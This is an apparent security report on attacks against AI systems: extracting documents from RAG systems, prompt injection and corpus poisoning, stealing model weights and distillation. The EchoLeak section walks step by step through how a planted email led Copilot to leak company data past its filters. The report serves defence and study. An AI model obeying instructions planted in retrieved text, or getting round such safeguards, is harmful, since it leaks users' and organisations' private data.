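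A filter can recognise a command to copy documents, so a method called IKEA asks ordinary questions instead. Each is on a topic close enough to the collection to retrieve something but far enough from earlier topics to avoid repeats. Yao and colleagues' RAGCrawler also asks ordinary questions, but it maps the people, products or problems mentioned in the answers and looks for gaps. If the map contains repairs for two faults in a product but none for a third, RAGCrawler asks about the third next.

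With 1,000 questions, RAGCrawler reached 66.8% of the documents on average, compared with 46.1% for IKEA and 9.6% for RAG-Thief. When the retrieval system used GPT-4o mini, which has built-in safeguards, RAG-Thief obtained nothing, while RAGCrawler still reached 47% to 80%. Running the attacker's own model cost between 33 and 53 cents per collection, not including any fees the target charged.

| Test | Collection | Questions | Model answering | Result |
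|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | One novel, 77,000 words | 100 | Custom GPT | 41.73% of the text |
| Qi and colleagues | Wikipedia articles, 1.57 million words | 100 | Custom GPT | 3.22% of the text |
| Zeng and colleagues | 500,000 emails | 250 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 208 close copies, about 0.04% |
| Di Maio and colleagues | 1,000 medical conversations | 4,305 rounds | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% of passages |
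| Di Maio and colleagues | 1,000 Wikipedia passages | 9,805 rounds | Phi-3.5 mini | 78.8% of passages |
| Di Maio and colleagues | 1,000 biomedical passages | 8,155 rounds | Llama 3.2 3B | 88.8% of passages |
| Yao and colleagues | Four sets of 1,000 documents | 1,000 per set | Four models, including GPT-4o mini | 66.8% of documents retrieved, on average |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because Yao and colleagues count a document once the system has retrieved it, even if the answer contains only one fact from it. In a more demanding test, they built a new RAG system from the stolen answers. It could answer 38% to 53% of the test questions, depending on the collection. One system built from IKEA's answers could answer fewer than 2%, although IKEA had reached 51% of the documents.

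*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction methods under the same conditions. Each method's score is the number of different passages it retrieved divided by the total number returned, so it measures how well the method avoids repeats, not how much of the collection it obtained. The best method, DGEA, scored 60.9%, and IKEA scored 24.5%.

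DGEA searches for strings of text whose embeddings are as far as possible from those of the passages already stolen. It works well only if the attacker uses the same embedding model as the target. Methods that write natural questions work about equally well whether or not the attacker knows which model the target uses, so they are the greater threat to a system whose workings are hidden. *LeakDojo* (2026), another study of these attacks, assumes an attacker who sees only the final answers, knows nothing about the configuration and can ask a limited number of questions.

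### What a stranger has to reach

SentinelLABS argues that an attacker needs none of these techniques on a system without access control. Asking the system to summarise the project roadmap, or to list the keys mentioned in the code, would be enough if the documents it can search contain the answer. That follows from how RAG works, but SentinelLABS did not try it on the open Ollama servers it found. Like Rapid7, it has only indirect evidence that some of the servers it found belong to RAG systems. Those servers offered both a chat model and an embedding model.

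The documents sit in a separate database, so a stranger who contacts the model server directly skips the search, and the model receives only what the stranger typed. To obtain documents by asking questions, the stranger has to reach the RAG application or another service that performs the search.

RAG applications may be better protected than the model servers behind them. Open WebUI, which can search uploaded documents, nearly always had a login in Intruder's scan. But a public customer-service chatbot is open on purpose, and its owner may not have checked every document it searches.

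An open vector database is worse than an open application, because a visitor can read it without going through a model or its safeguards. Hammouchi and Lenzini include vector databases among the AI services now exposed on the internet, where scanners find them within hours. Most store the original passages beside their embeddings, so a database that lets callers list its records will return an exact copy of each passage once. At 100 records a request, ten requests would copy the 1,000 passages that RAGCrawler only partly covered with thousands of questions.

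Some owners keep the texts elsewhere and store only the embeddings, but this offers limited protection. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, published in 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. Their program computes the embedding of its guess, compares it with the original, corrects the guess and repeats. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word.

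Passages in a RAG system are usually several times longer, and longer texts are harder to recover exactly. The attacker also needs to run the same embedding model, which an open model server may supply. Owners should therefore protect stored embeddings as carefully as the documents, with a login on the database and a network that only the application can reach.

### Testing the defences

The easiest defence is to tell the model not to repeat the retrieved text, but this barely helped in Qi and colleagues' test. With Llama 3 8B, the instruction lowered the share of text they could reconstruct from 88.88% to 87.57%. They also tried PINE, a technique that changes how the model treats the position of text in its prompt, so that a command at the end has less influence. PINE alone reduced the share to 58.03%, and combining it with the instruction reduced it to 52.34%.

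Qi and colleagues define these percentages as shares of the whole collection. That is hard to believe, because recovering 89% of 1.57 million words with 230 questions would require about 6,000 new words per answer. The percentages are more likely shares of the retrieved text, and they can still be used to compare defences.

Instructions worked better in the 2026 benchmark, where Qi, Sahu and colleagues told the model not to reveal raw or private information. This reduced leakage for most attack methods, but not for IKEA, because its questions look legitimate and its answers contain little copied text. A separate model that screened incoming questions also blocked most attacks but not IKEA. When Yao and colleagues tested such a filter, it flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's questions. Rewriting questions before the search, which some systems do partly to remove hidden commands, helped the attacker.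 With Llama 3.1 8B, RAGCrawler's average coverage rose from 69% to 74% because the clearer questions retrieved more relevant documents.

Filters can also compare an answer with the retrieved passages and block long copied stretches. *RAGLeak* (2026) notes that such filters readily detect word-for-word copying, while paraphrased answers overlap less with the original but may lose details. The paper also presents an attack that avoids this trade-off, in which the attacker supplies the victim with a tampered model that outputs the passages in encoded form when a question contains a secret trigger. Owners who use a model from an unknown publisher therefore can't rely on a filter that looks for matching words.

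Having the model summarise the passages reduces copying while still letting it answer. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that, for one attack on a collection of Vietnamese medical questions, summaries cut the overlap between answers and passages from 100% to about 4%. On Chinese medical conversations, the overlap for the same attack fell only from 61% to 36%. Low overlap doesn't guarantee privacy, since a one-line summary can contain a phone number. When Zeng and colleagues added summaries, untargeted attacks recovered about half as much, but attacks extracted more personal details from the Enron emails. They suggest a summary keeps the information a targeted question asks for.

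A similarity threshold makes the database return nothing when no passage is close to the question. In the benchmark, a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5 stopped nearly all retrieval by attackers, but the system also missed many passages that legitimate users needed. A threshold of 0.3 hindered attacks that used random or artificial text but had much less effect on natural questions.

Permissions at retrieval don't depend on how a question is worded. The owner labels each passage with the people or groups allowed to read it, and the database excludes the passages a user isn't allowed to read before it looks for the nearest matches. In the office handbook from the start of this report, only the staff who need the storeroom's alarm code could get it, because the model wouldn't receive the code when answering anyone else. If an account may read 50 of 1,000 passages, its user can obtain at most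 5% of the collection, however many questions they ask.

The system must take the user's identity from the login, since anyone can claim to be a manager in a prompt. It must also update the labels when permissions on the original documents change. A common mistake would be to let the application search with one account that can read everything and rely on the model to decide what to reveal. If the application does the filtering, a stranger can bypass it by connecting directly to the database.

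The four defences in the 2026 benchmark did not include permissions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy in RAG, cites a proof of concept that uses permissions to manage sensitive patient profiles. The case for permissions therefore rests more on reasoning than on measured leakage, but the reasoning is strong, because a model can't repeat a passage it hasn't received. Permissions don't help against a thief with an employee's login, who can read whatever the employee can.

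Permissions also can't protect a collection that every customer may search, such as a paid technical-support library whose owner wants to prevent wholesale copying. A limit on questions slows copying. At 50 questions a day, RAGCrawler would need 12 days to reach 70% of the easiest collection in Yao and colleagues' tests and 81 days for the hardest. Half of the easiest would take five days. The limit has to apply to an account, because a visitor without one can start again from a new internet address. Even then, an attacker with several accounts can divide the work. Yao and colleagues recommend examining a user's whole sequence of questions, since each one looks harmless alone, but they have not yet tested whether this would catch their own attack.

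## EchoLeak and poisoned documents: attacks through what the model retrieves

Limiting questions doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't need to ask any. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that one email from outside a company could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak the company's private information. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email employees who do.

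Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). It is a case of indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instructions were in material the model read.

### From an outside email to a leak

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how Aim's researchers got past a different protection at each step:

1. **Delivery.** Microsoft's filter for prompt injection missed the email because its instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
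2. **Retrieval.** The email was long, with sections on common topics such as leave and staff onboarding, so many different questions would retrieve it. Copilot then put it in the same prompt as the company's internal documents.
3. **Collection.** The instructions told Copilot to add the most sensitive information in its prompt to a web address that the attacker controlled. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but the filter didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
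4. **Sending.** The link was for an image, which a browser loads without a click. The browser would accept images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, including the attacker's.
5. **Concealment.** The email also said not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't list it as a source.

The employee still had to ask Copilot something for this attack to work, although Aim calls it "zero-click". Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss as saying that Copilot scans email in the background and follows the instructions when it reads them. But in Ravia's more detailed account, Copilot retrieves the email in response to a question. The attacker therefore couldn't choose when the leak happened, and could obtain only what was in Copilot's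 prompt at that moment, such as the earlier conversation and the files it had just fetched.

Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found more problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers that month. Aim published its findings on 11 June 2025. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers, and that customers did not need to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft also said in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation either, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the flaw's catalogue entry. Customers would have struggled to check this, because an employee would have seen at most a broken image.

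Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call the attack the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in real use. However, the only known attackers were Aim's researchers. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post about Ravia's report, notes that a dozen other products had already had similar leaks, but those required the victim to click a link.

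Aim's accounts disagree about whether organisations using Copilot could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, but Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page, says organisations could set Copilot to ignore outside email. That setting should have stopped this attack, though Copilot's answers would have left out anything in emails from an organisation's customers or suppliers.

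### Why Copilot followed the email

As in any RAG system, Copilot's model receives its instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved material as one text. It therefore cannot reliably distinguish the contents of a stranger's email from instructions it should follow.

Attackers once exploited databases in a similar way, by typing commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, and Reddy and Gujral point out that ordinary language has no fixed structure that a filter could check. Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

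Checking users' permissions at retrieval is the strongest defence against people who extract documents with their own questions, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak. The employee was allowed to read both the email and the files, so the search correctly returned both.

Other assistants have had the same weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent find sensitive messages, put the data in a web address and visit that address. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have seen it.

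Microsoft has since fixed more flaws in Copilot. It describes *CVE-2026-42824* in nearly the same terms as EchoLeak, as command injection that lets an outsider obtain information over a network. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers another leak. The descriptions are too short to show whether either attack used retrieved text, but they suggest that fixing EchoLeak's chain of weaknesses did not secure Copilot.

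### False passages among millions

A planted text can do harm without containing any instructions. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted false statements to make a RAG system give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. The database had to return each text for that question, and the model had to give the wrong answer after reading it.

To meet the retrieval condition, the researchers began each text with the question itself. They then added a false statement of about 30 words, written by GPT-4. If a model didn't give the wrong answer after reading the statement, they had GPT-4 rewrite it. A successful statement took fewer than three attempts on average.

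The office handbook example from the start of this report shows why copying the question works. The question about unused holiday had the embedding (0.8, 0.2), and the true passage about leave scored 0.991. Suppose an attacker plants the text "Can I keep my unused holiday? Staff lose all unused leave in December", with the embedding (0.82, 0.18). This text would score 0.9996 and rank above the true passage.

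Zou and colleagues used three collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. They chose 100 questions for each collection and planted five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. The size of the collection offered little protection because the system retrieved only the five texts closest to each question, and usually all five were planted.

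The researchers also tested the parts separately. On the smallest collection, Natural Questions, planting only the question produced the wrong answer 3% of the time, although the database always returned it. Planting only the false statement succeeded 69% of the time, although the database returned only about half of the planted texts. On HotpotQA, it succeeded every time. Owners therefore can't rely on finding planted texts by looking for ones that begin with a question.

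Ordinary testing is also unlikely to reveal the attack. When the researchers asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the planted texts changed none of the answers.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. Zou and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA when the system retrieved 50 texts, only about five of which were planted. These findings are compatible, since many of the other texts may not have contained the answer.

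### Tests with more realistic retrieval

Many working systems have a reranker, a second model that reads each candidate text together with the question and keeps the best ones. This takes more computing than comparing embeddings, but it makes copying the question into a planted text less effective. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that adding a reranker reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 72.6% to between 31.6% and 34.8%, depending on the reranker. They had trained the rerankers only on ordinary documents. They also appended the question to every candidate, so planted texts gained no advantage from containing it. Without an attack, the rerankers still helped, raising the share of correct answers from 33.4% to as much as 41.4%.

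Splitting long documents into passages can also separate the part of a planted document that attracts the search from the part that misleads the model. *Confundo* (2026) points out that earlier studies often used documents too short to need splitting. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested splitting and reranking together, and PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 84–93% to 12–17%. The reranker may account for most of this drop, because PoisonedRAG's original texts were short enough to fit whole into the largest passages tested, which were 512 characters long.

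Both teams then designed attacks that overcome these obstacles. Nie and colleagues' attack, CRCP, makes each part of a document convincing by itself and uses publicly available rerankers to improve the wording. It succeeded 89–96% of the time against the full system, but about 56% of the time without the step aimed at the reranker. Yang and colleagues change about 1% of a planted text's characters to raise its rank, and report that their attack still works with a single planted document.

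| Defence | Tested by | Attack | Success without it | Success with it | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question before the search | Zou and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 91–99% | 79–93% | An extra model call per question |
| Removing duplicate texts | Zou and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 91–99% | 91–99% | Little |
| Retrieving 50 texts instead of five | Zou and colleagues | PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA | 99% | 41% | Ten times as many texts for the model to read |
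| Reranker | Yang and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 73% | 32–35% | A second model reads every candidate |
| Splitting and reranking | Nie and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% | A second model reads every candidate |
| Splitting and reranking | Nie and colleagues | CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% | A second model reads every candidate |
| Four published defences, each added to splitting and reranking | Nie and colleagues | CRCP | 89–96% | 65–86% | Extra processing of the retrieved texts |

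A reranker is therefore worth having against copied or careless attacks, but it won't stop an attacker who prepares for it. These percentages apply only when the attacker has already planted the text and knows roughly what someone will ask.

### Who can plant a text

Anyone who can email an employee can plant text in a system that searches that employee's mailbox. Employees, contractors and sometimes customers can edit shared pages. If the system draws on public websites, an attacker can publish a page or edit an existing one. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could get harmful edits into 6.5% of the Wikipedia documents that AI developers collect.

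None of these people needs to reach an exposed server. An attacker who plants text in an open vector database does, but gains more control. A visitor with write permission can add passages directly, without getting them past a spam filter or an editor. If the visitor can also delete records, they can remove the true passages so that the false ones don't have to outrank them. The visitors who planted altered system prompts on the decoy servers also needed an open server, but they were changing the model's instructions rather than its documents.

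### Stopping instructions and limiting lies

The defences against EchoLeak and PoisonedRAG differ because EchoLeak's email contained commands while PoisonedRAG's texts contained false information.

One defence against commands hidden in retrieved text is to mark that text and tell the model not to obey anything inside the marks. In 2024 Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, and attack success fell from over 50% to below 2%. Marking is easy to add, because the application only has to change how it presents the text. But the attacks in that test weren't designed to get around it. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had tailored attacks to 12 defences, including this one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.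 Marking is useful as an extra layer, but an owner shouldn't rely on it alone to protect private files.

Willison argues that data theft becomes possible when a system combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

Preventing data from leaving is usually the least disruptive defense. The chat window can refuse to load outside images or display outside links, so users lose some convenience but still get their answers. EchoLeak shows that a list of approved sites can fail if it includes a service that fetches any address on request, because an attacker can send data out through that service. For an agent that browses the web, as in ShadowLeak, the restriction has to cover the agent's own connections too.

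Separating privileges keeps private data away from untrusted text. Reddy and Gujral recommend that outside email never enter the same prompt as internal documents, though they did not test this. An application could record where each passage came from, answer questions about company files in one prompt and summarise outside email in another. But it could not then answer a question that needs both, such as whether a supplier's invoice matches the contract.

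Another design keeps untrusted text from choosing actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, in which one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the retrieved material but can't use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the owner's rules before sending anything. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of AI agents, compared with 84% for an unprotected system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. An email could not add a step to the plan, but it could still influence the wording of an answer, so the chat window would also need to block outside images.

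None of this stops PoisonedRAG, because a false leave policy contains no command to block and the attack doesn't need to send data out. The owner instead has to control who can add documents. An application that only answers questions should have a read-only key to the database, so that a stranger who hijacks the application can't add anything. For topics where a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as payments or medical advice, the owner can restrict the search to documents that a named person has approved. Answers should show their sources, and each passage should have a record of who added it. If a passage turns out to be false, the owner can then find and delete everything else that person added.

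## Copying a model from its server, and reconstructing one from its answers

An attacker who reaches a model server may want the model rather than the documents behind it. If it is an open Ollama server, the attacker can have it send an exact copy of the weights to another machine. If the server only answers questions, the attacker can use the answers to work out a small part of the weights or to train an imitation.

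### Sending the weights to a stranger's registry

*More Models, More ProbLLMs*, published by the security company Oligo in October 2024, describes six weaknesses that Oligo had reported to Ollama's developers. The developers accepted four as flaws but disputed the other two, model theft and model poisoning, neither of which received a CVE number or a patch. In model theft, a caller makes the server push a model to an address the caller controls, and in model poisoning, the caller makes the server pull a model from such an address.

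The theft uses Ollama's push operation as designed. Ollama's registry requires an account, but a thief can push models to their own registry, which can accept anything. Each push request names one model, so a thief needs one request per model, not a single request for every model on the server, as Oligo writes.

Copying a model from its server can take only minutes. A sample model list published by Hou and colleagues includes an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that takes up 4.9 gigabytes. Uploading it would take about six and a half minutes at 100 megabits a second, or 33 minutes on a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second. The largest model LeakIX mentions, at 42 gigabytes, would take 56 minutes at the faster speed.

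Copying a model from its server leaves the original in place and working, so nothing looks wrong afterwards. The only traces are the outgoing traffic and an entry in the proxy's log, if the owner has one.

Ollama's developers again recommended a proxy, this time to filter which endpoints users can reach. Oligo replied that many owners don't know to do this, because every operation shares one port and the documentation didn't tell them to separate any. It pointed to two other model servers, TorchServe and Triton, which put management operations on a separate port. That helps only owners who open the inference port and keep the management port closed.

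A proxy that passes on only generation and chat requests blocks push, along with pull, create, copy and delete. Limiting the server's outgoing connections to known registries also helps. Oligo found that a quarter of about 10,000 internet-facing Ollama servers ran versions with the flaws it had reported. Updating them is not enough to prevent theft by push, which depends on who can reach the operation rather than on the version.

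### What the owner loses

Most open servers run public models, so a thief gains nothing by copying them. Cisco thought most of the rarest model names on the servers it found belonged to self-trained or customised models, but it doesn't say how many there were. LeakIX doesn't explain how it recognised the proprietary models it reports.

Anyone can probably download "yantien/llama3.1-uncensored", which is also in Hou and colleagues' sample list. The name sounds like someone's private version, but it has the form that Ollama's registry uses for models its users publish. None of these studies documents an actual theft.

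A competitor that obtained a copy of a company's custom model would get the result of the training without paying for it, and the company couldn't revoke the copy as it could a stolen key. The thief could also search the copy for weaknesses offline, where the company can't log or limit requests.

A custom model may reveal some of the data used to train it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and others recovered more than 600 memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, including names and contact details, by sampling its output. Models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of data, can also reveal that data. Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah and colleagues found in 2022 that these models were most vulnerable when developers had retrained only the last layer, and less vulnerable when they had trained small add-ons called adapters.

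Having the weights makes this kind of search easier. The thief can compare how probable a passage is under the custom model and under the public model it came from. A passage that is far more probable under the custom model may have been in the company's data. Owners should protect the weights as carefully as the training records, and remove names, keys and repeated passages from those records before training. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw through which an upload can leak the server's memory, exposing data unrelated to training.

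### Finding a layer in the scores

Cisco also warns that attackers can "reconstruct model parameters" by querying an exposed server repeatedly, though it did not test this. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is possible for one layer of a commercial model.

In its last step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, giving higher scores to tokens that are more likely to come next. It computes these scores from the hidden state h, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and is shorter than the list of scores. The length of h is the model's hidden width. The last layer, W, is a table of weights with one row for each token. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in that token's row by the corresponding number in h and adds the products. The scores for the whole vocabulary are the matrix product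 W·h.

Suppose a model has a hidden width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens. The rows of W are (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no", (1, 1) for "maybe" and (2, −1) for "never". The attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores.

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

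The scores for C are twice those for A plus those for B. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of those for A and B, because the model produces all four scores from only two numbers. The attacker can therefore conclude that the hidden width is two.

The same scores give a version of the last layer. Reading down the columns for prompts A and B, the attacker gets (1, 3) for "yes", (2, 1) for "no", (3, 4) for "maybe" and (0, 5) for "never". These rows have the same relationships as the true rows, though the numbers differ. In both versions, for example, the row for "maybe" is the sum of the rows for "yes" and "no". The attacker can't find the true rows from the scores, because many pairs of W and h give the same scores. Doubling every number in W and halving every hidden state, for instance, would leave the scores unchanged. In mathematical terms, the attacker has recovered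 the layer up to a linear transformation.

An attacker who knows the hidden states can remove this uncertainty. Anyone could compute these states if a company took a public model and retrained only its last layer, since the other layers would still be public. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on models of this kind.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no set of scores is an exact combination of the others. The researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard method that ranks the independent patterns in a table by strength, and looked for a sudden drop in strength. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the drop came at 2,047, one less than the true width of 2,048. The method was exact or off by one for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

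### From five probabilities to a full set of scores

Commercial services did not show customers every score. OpenAI's service gave the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which differ from the scores by the same amount for every token in that answer. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose, a feature meant for steering the output.

Together, these features revealed the scores of tokens outside the top five. Suppose the most likely token has a score of 9 and a second token has a score of 2, too low to appear in the top five. Adding 10 to the second token's score raises it to 12, so its log probability appears, 3 above the first token's. Subtracting the 10 shows that its original score was 7 below the first token's. One request could measure four tokens this way, with the most likely token as the reference.

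The attack takes many requests, but they are affordable. OpenAI's small model ada had a hidden width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so measuring every token for 1,024 prompts, at four tokens per request, takes about 13 million requests. Carlini and colleagues report using fewer than 20 million requests, costing $4.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the hidden width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
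|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers did not extract the last layer of the three newer models, to keep the weights secure. At OpenAI's request, they also withheld the width of the GPT-3.5 models. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same weakness independently, published an estimate of about 4,096.

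Before the findings were published, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding requests that use both the bias and the log probabilities, a combination that makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Removing the log probabilities alone would not stop it, because an attacker can adjust the biases until a different token comes out on top and work out the scores from the size of the adjustment. Removing the bias feature does stop these attacks, but it would also take the feature away from customers who use it to control the output.

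Cisco's warning is therefore true only in a narrow sense. The last layer of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 32,000 rows of 8,192 numbers, or about 262 million weights, which is 0.4% of the model. The share is about 2% for the seven-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the steps between layers are not simple multiplications. The hidden width is, however, a clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

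An attacker has even less reason to try this on an open Ollama server, because the "show" operation reports the model's hidden width to anyone who calls it and the "push" operation sends every layer.

### Copying behaviour instead of weights

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The new model has its own weights, and often a different design, but learns to respond similarly. AI companies often use the method legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

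Just Security reported that three leading US developers disclosed campaigns of this kind in February 2026. OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions and were collecting its models' answers. Google's threat intelligence group described one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

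Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports the largest numbers. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models to three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

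Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's traffic also matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Like Microsoft in the Storm-2139 case, Anthropic ran the service and could see the accounts. But outsiders can't check its evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

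Anthropic's longer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives that report's figures for five companies. The figures cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
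| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic had given a much lower figure for Alibaba in a letter to two US senators: 28.8 million exchanges from April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. If that count included all of June, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must have occurred in July, an average of at least 3.9 million a day. But the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, so the earlier count must have stopped before the end of June or missed much of the traffic.

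### What the accused companies and China answered

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. The fullest reply came from the Chinese government, after the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That reply addresses distillation itself, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and unauthorised copying.

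Fortune (2026) points out that copying is not always easy to distinguish from normal practice. The US agencies' list of models that Moonshot copied includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use.

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, but some of their evidence is inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek copied a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The dozen include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so it couldn't have used either model to train it, though it may have used them for later versions.

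### How much an imitation gains

A count of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying companies gained. One coding task can involve dozens of exchanges, and some of the traffic may be ordinary use. The US agencies say MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for their own software work. EconoTimes notes that none of the disclosures measures how much China's AI industry depends on distillation.

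Experiments in reconstructing a model from its answers have had mixed results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The imitations copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but improved little on tasks that those answers didn't cover.

Distilling a model's reasoning has worked better. In 2025, DeepSeek tested this with its own R1 and a public model with 32 billion parameters. The public model scored 47% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when trained by trial and error, and 72.6% when trained instead on about 800,000 examples, most of them with R1's reasoning. An attacker might therefore need far fewer exchanges than Anthropic counted, provided the answers include the reasoning.

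Anthropic's own test supports the same conclusion. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic announces progress against distillation"), reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A model trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. 许 gives no score for the model before training, so the results show how much more full reasoning helped than summaries, but not how much distillation helped in total.

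### Making distillation harder

Anthropic has concentrated on hiding the reasoning because it is so valuable. New API accounts can no longer edit the history of a conversation, which attackers had done to extract protected reasoning. Software also looks for requests designed to extract it, such as asking the model to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic lowers the limits on accounts that keep trying and charges for most of the requests it blocks.

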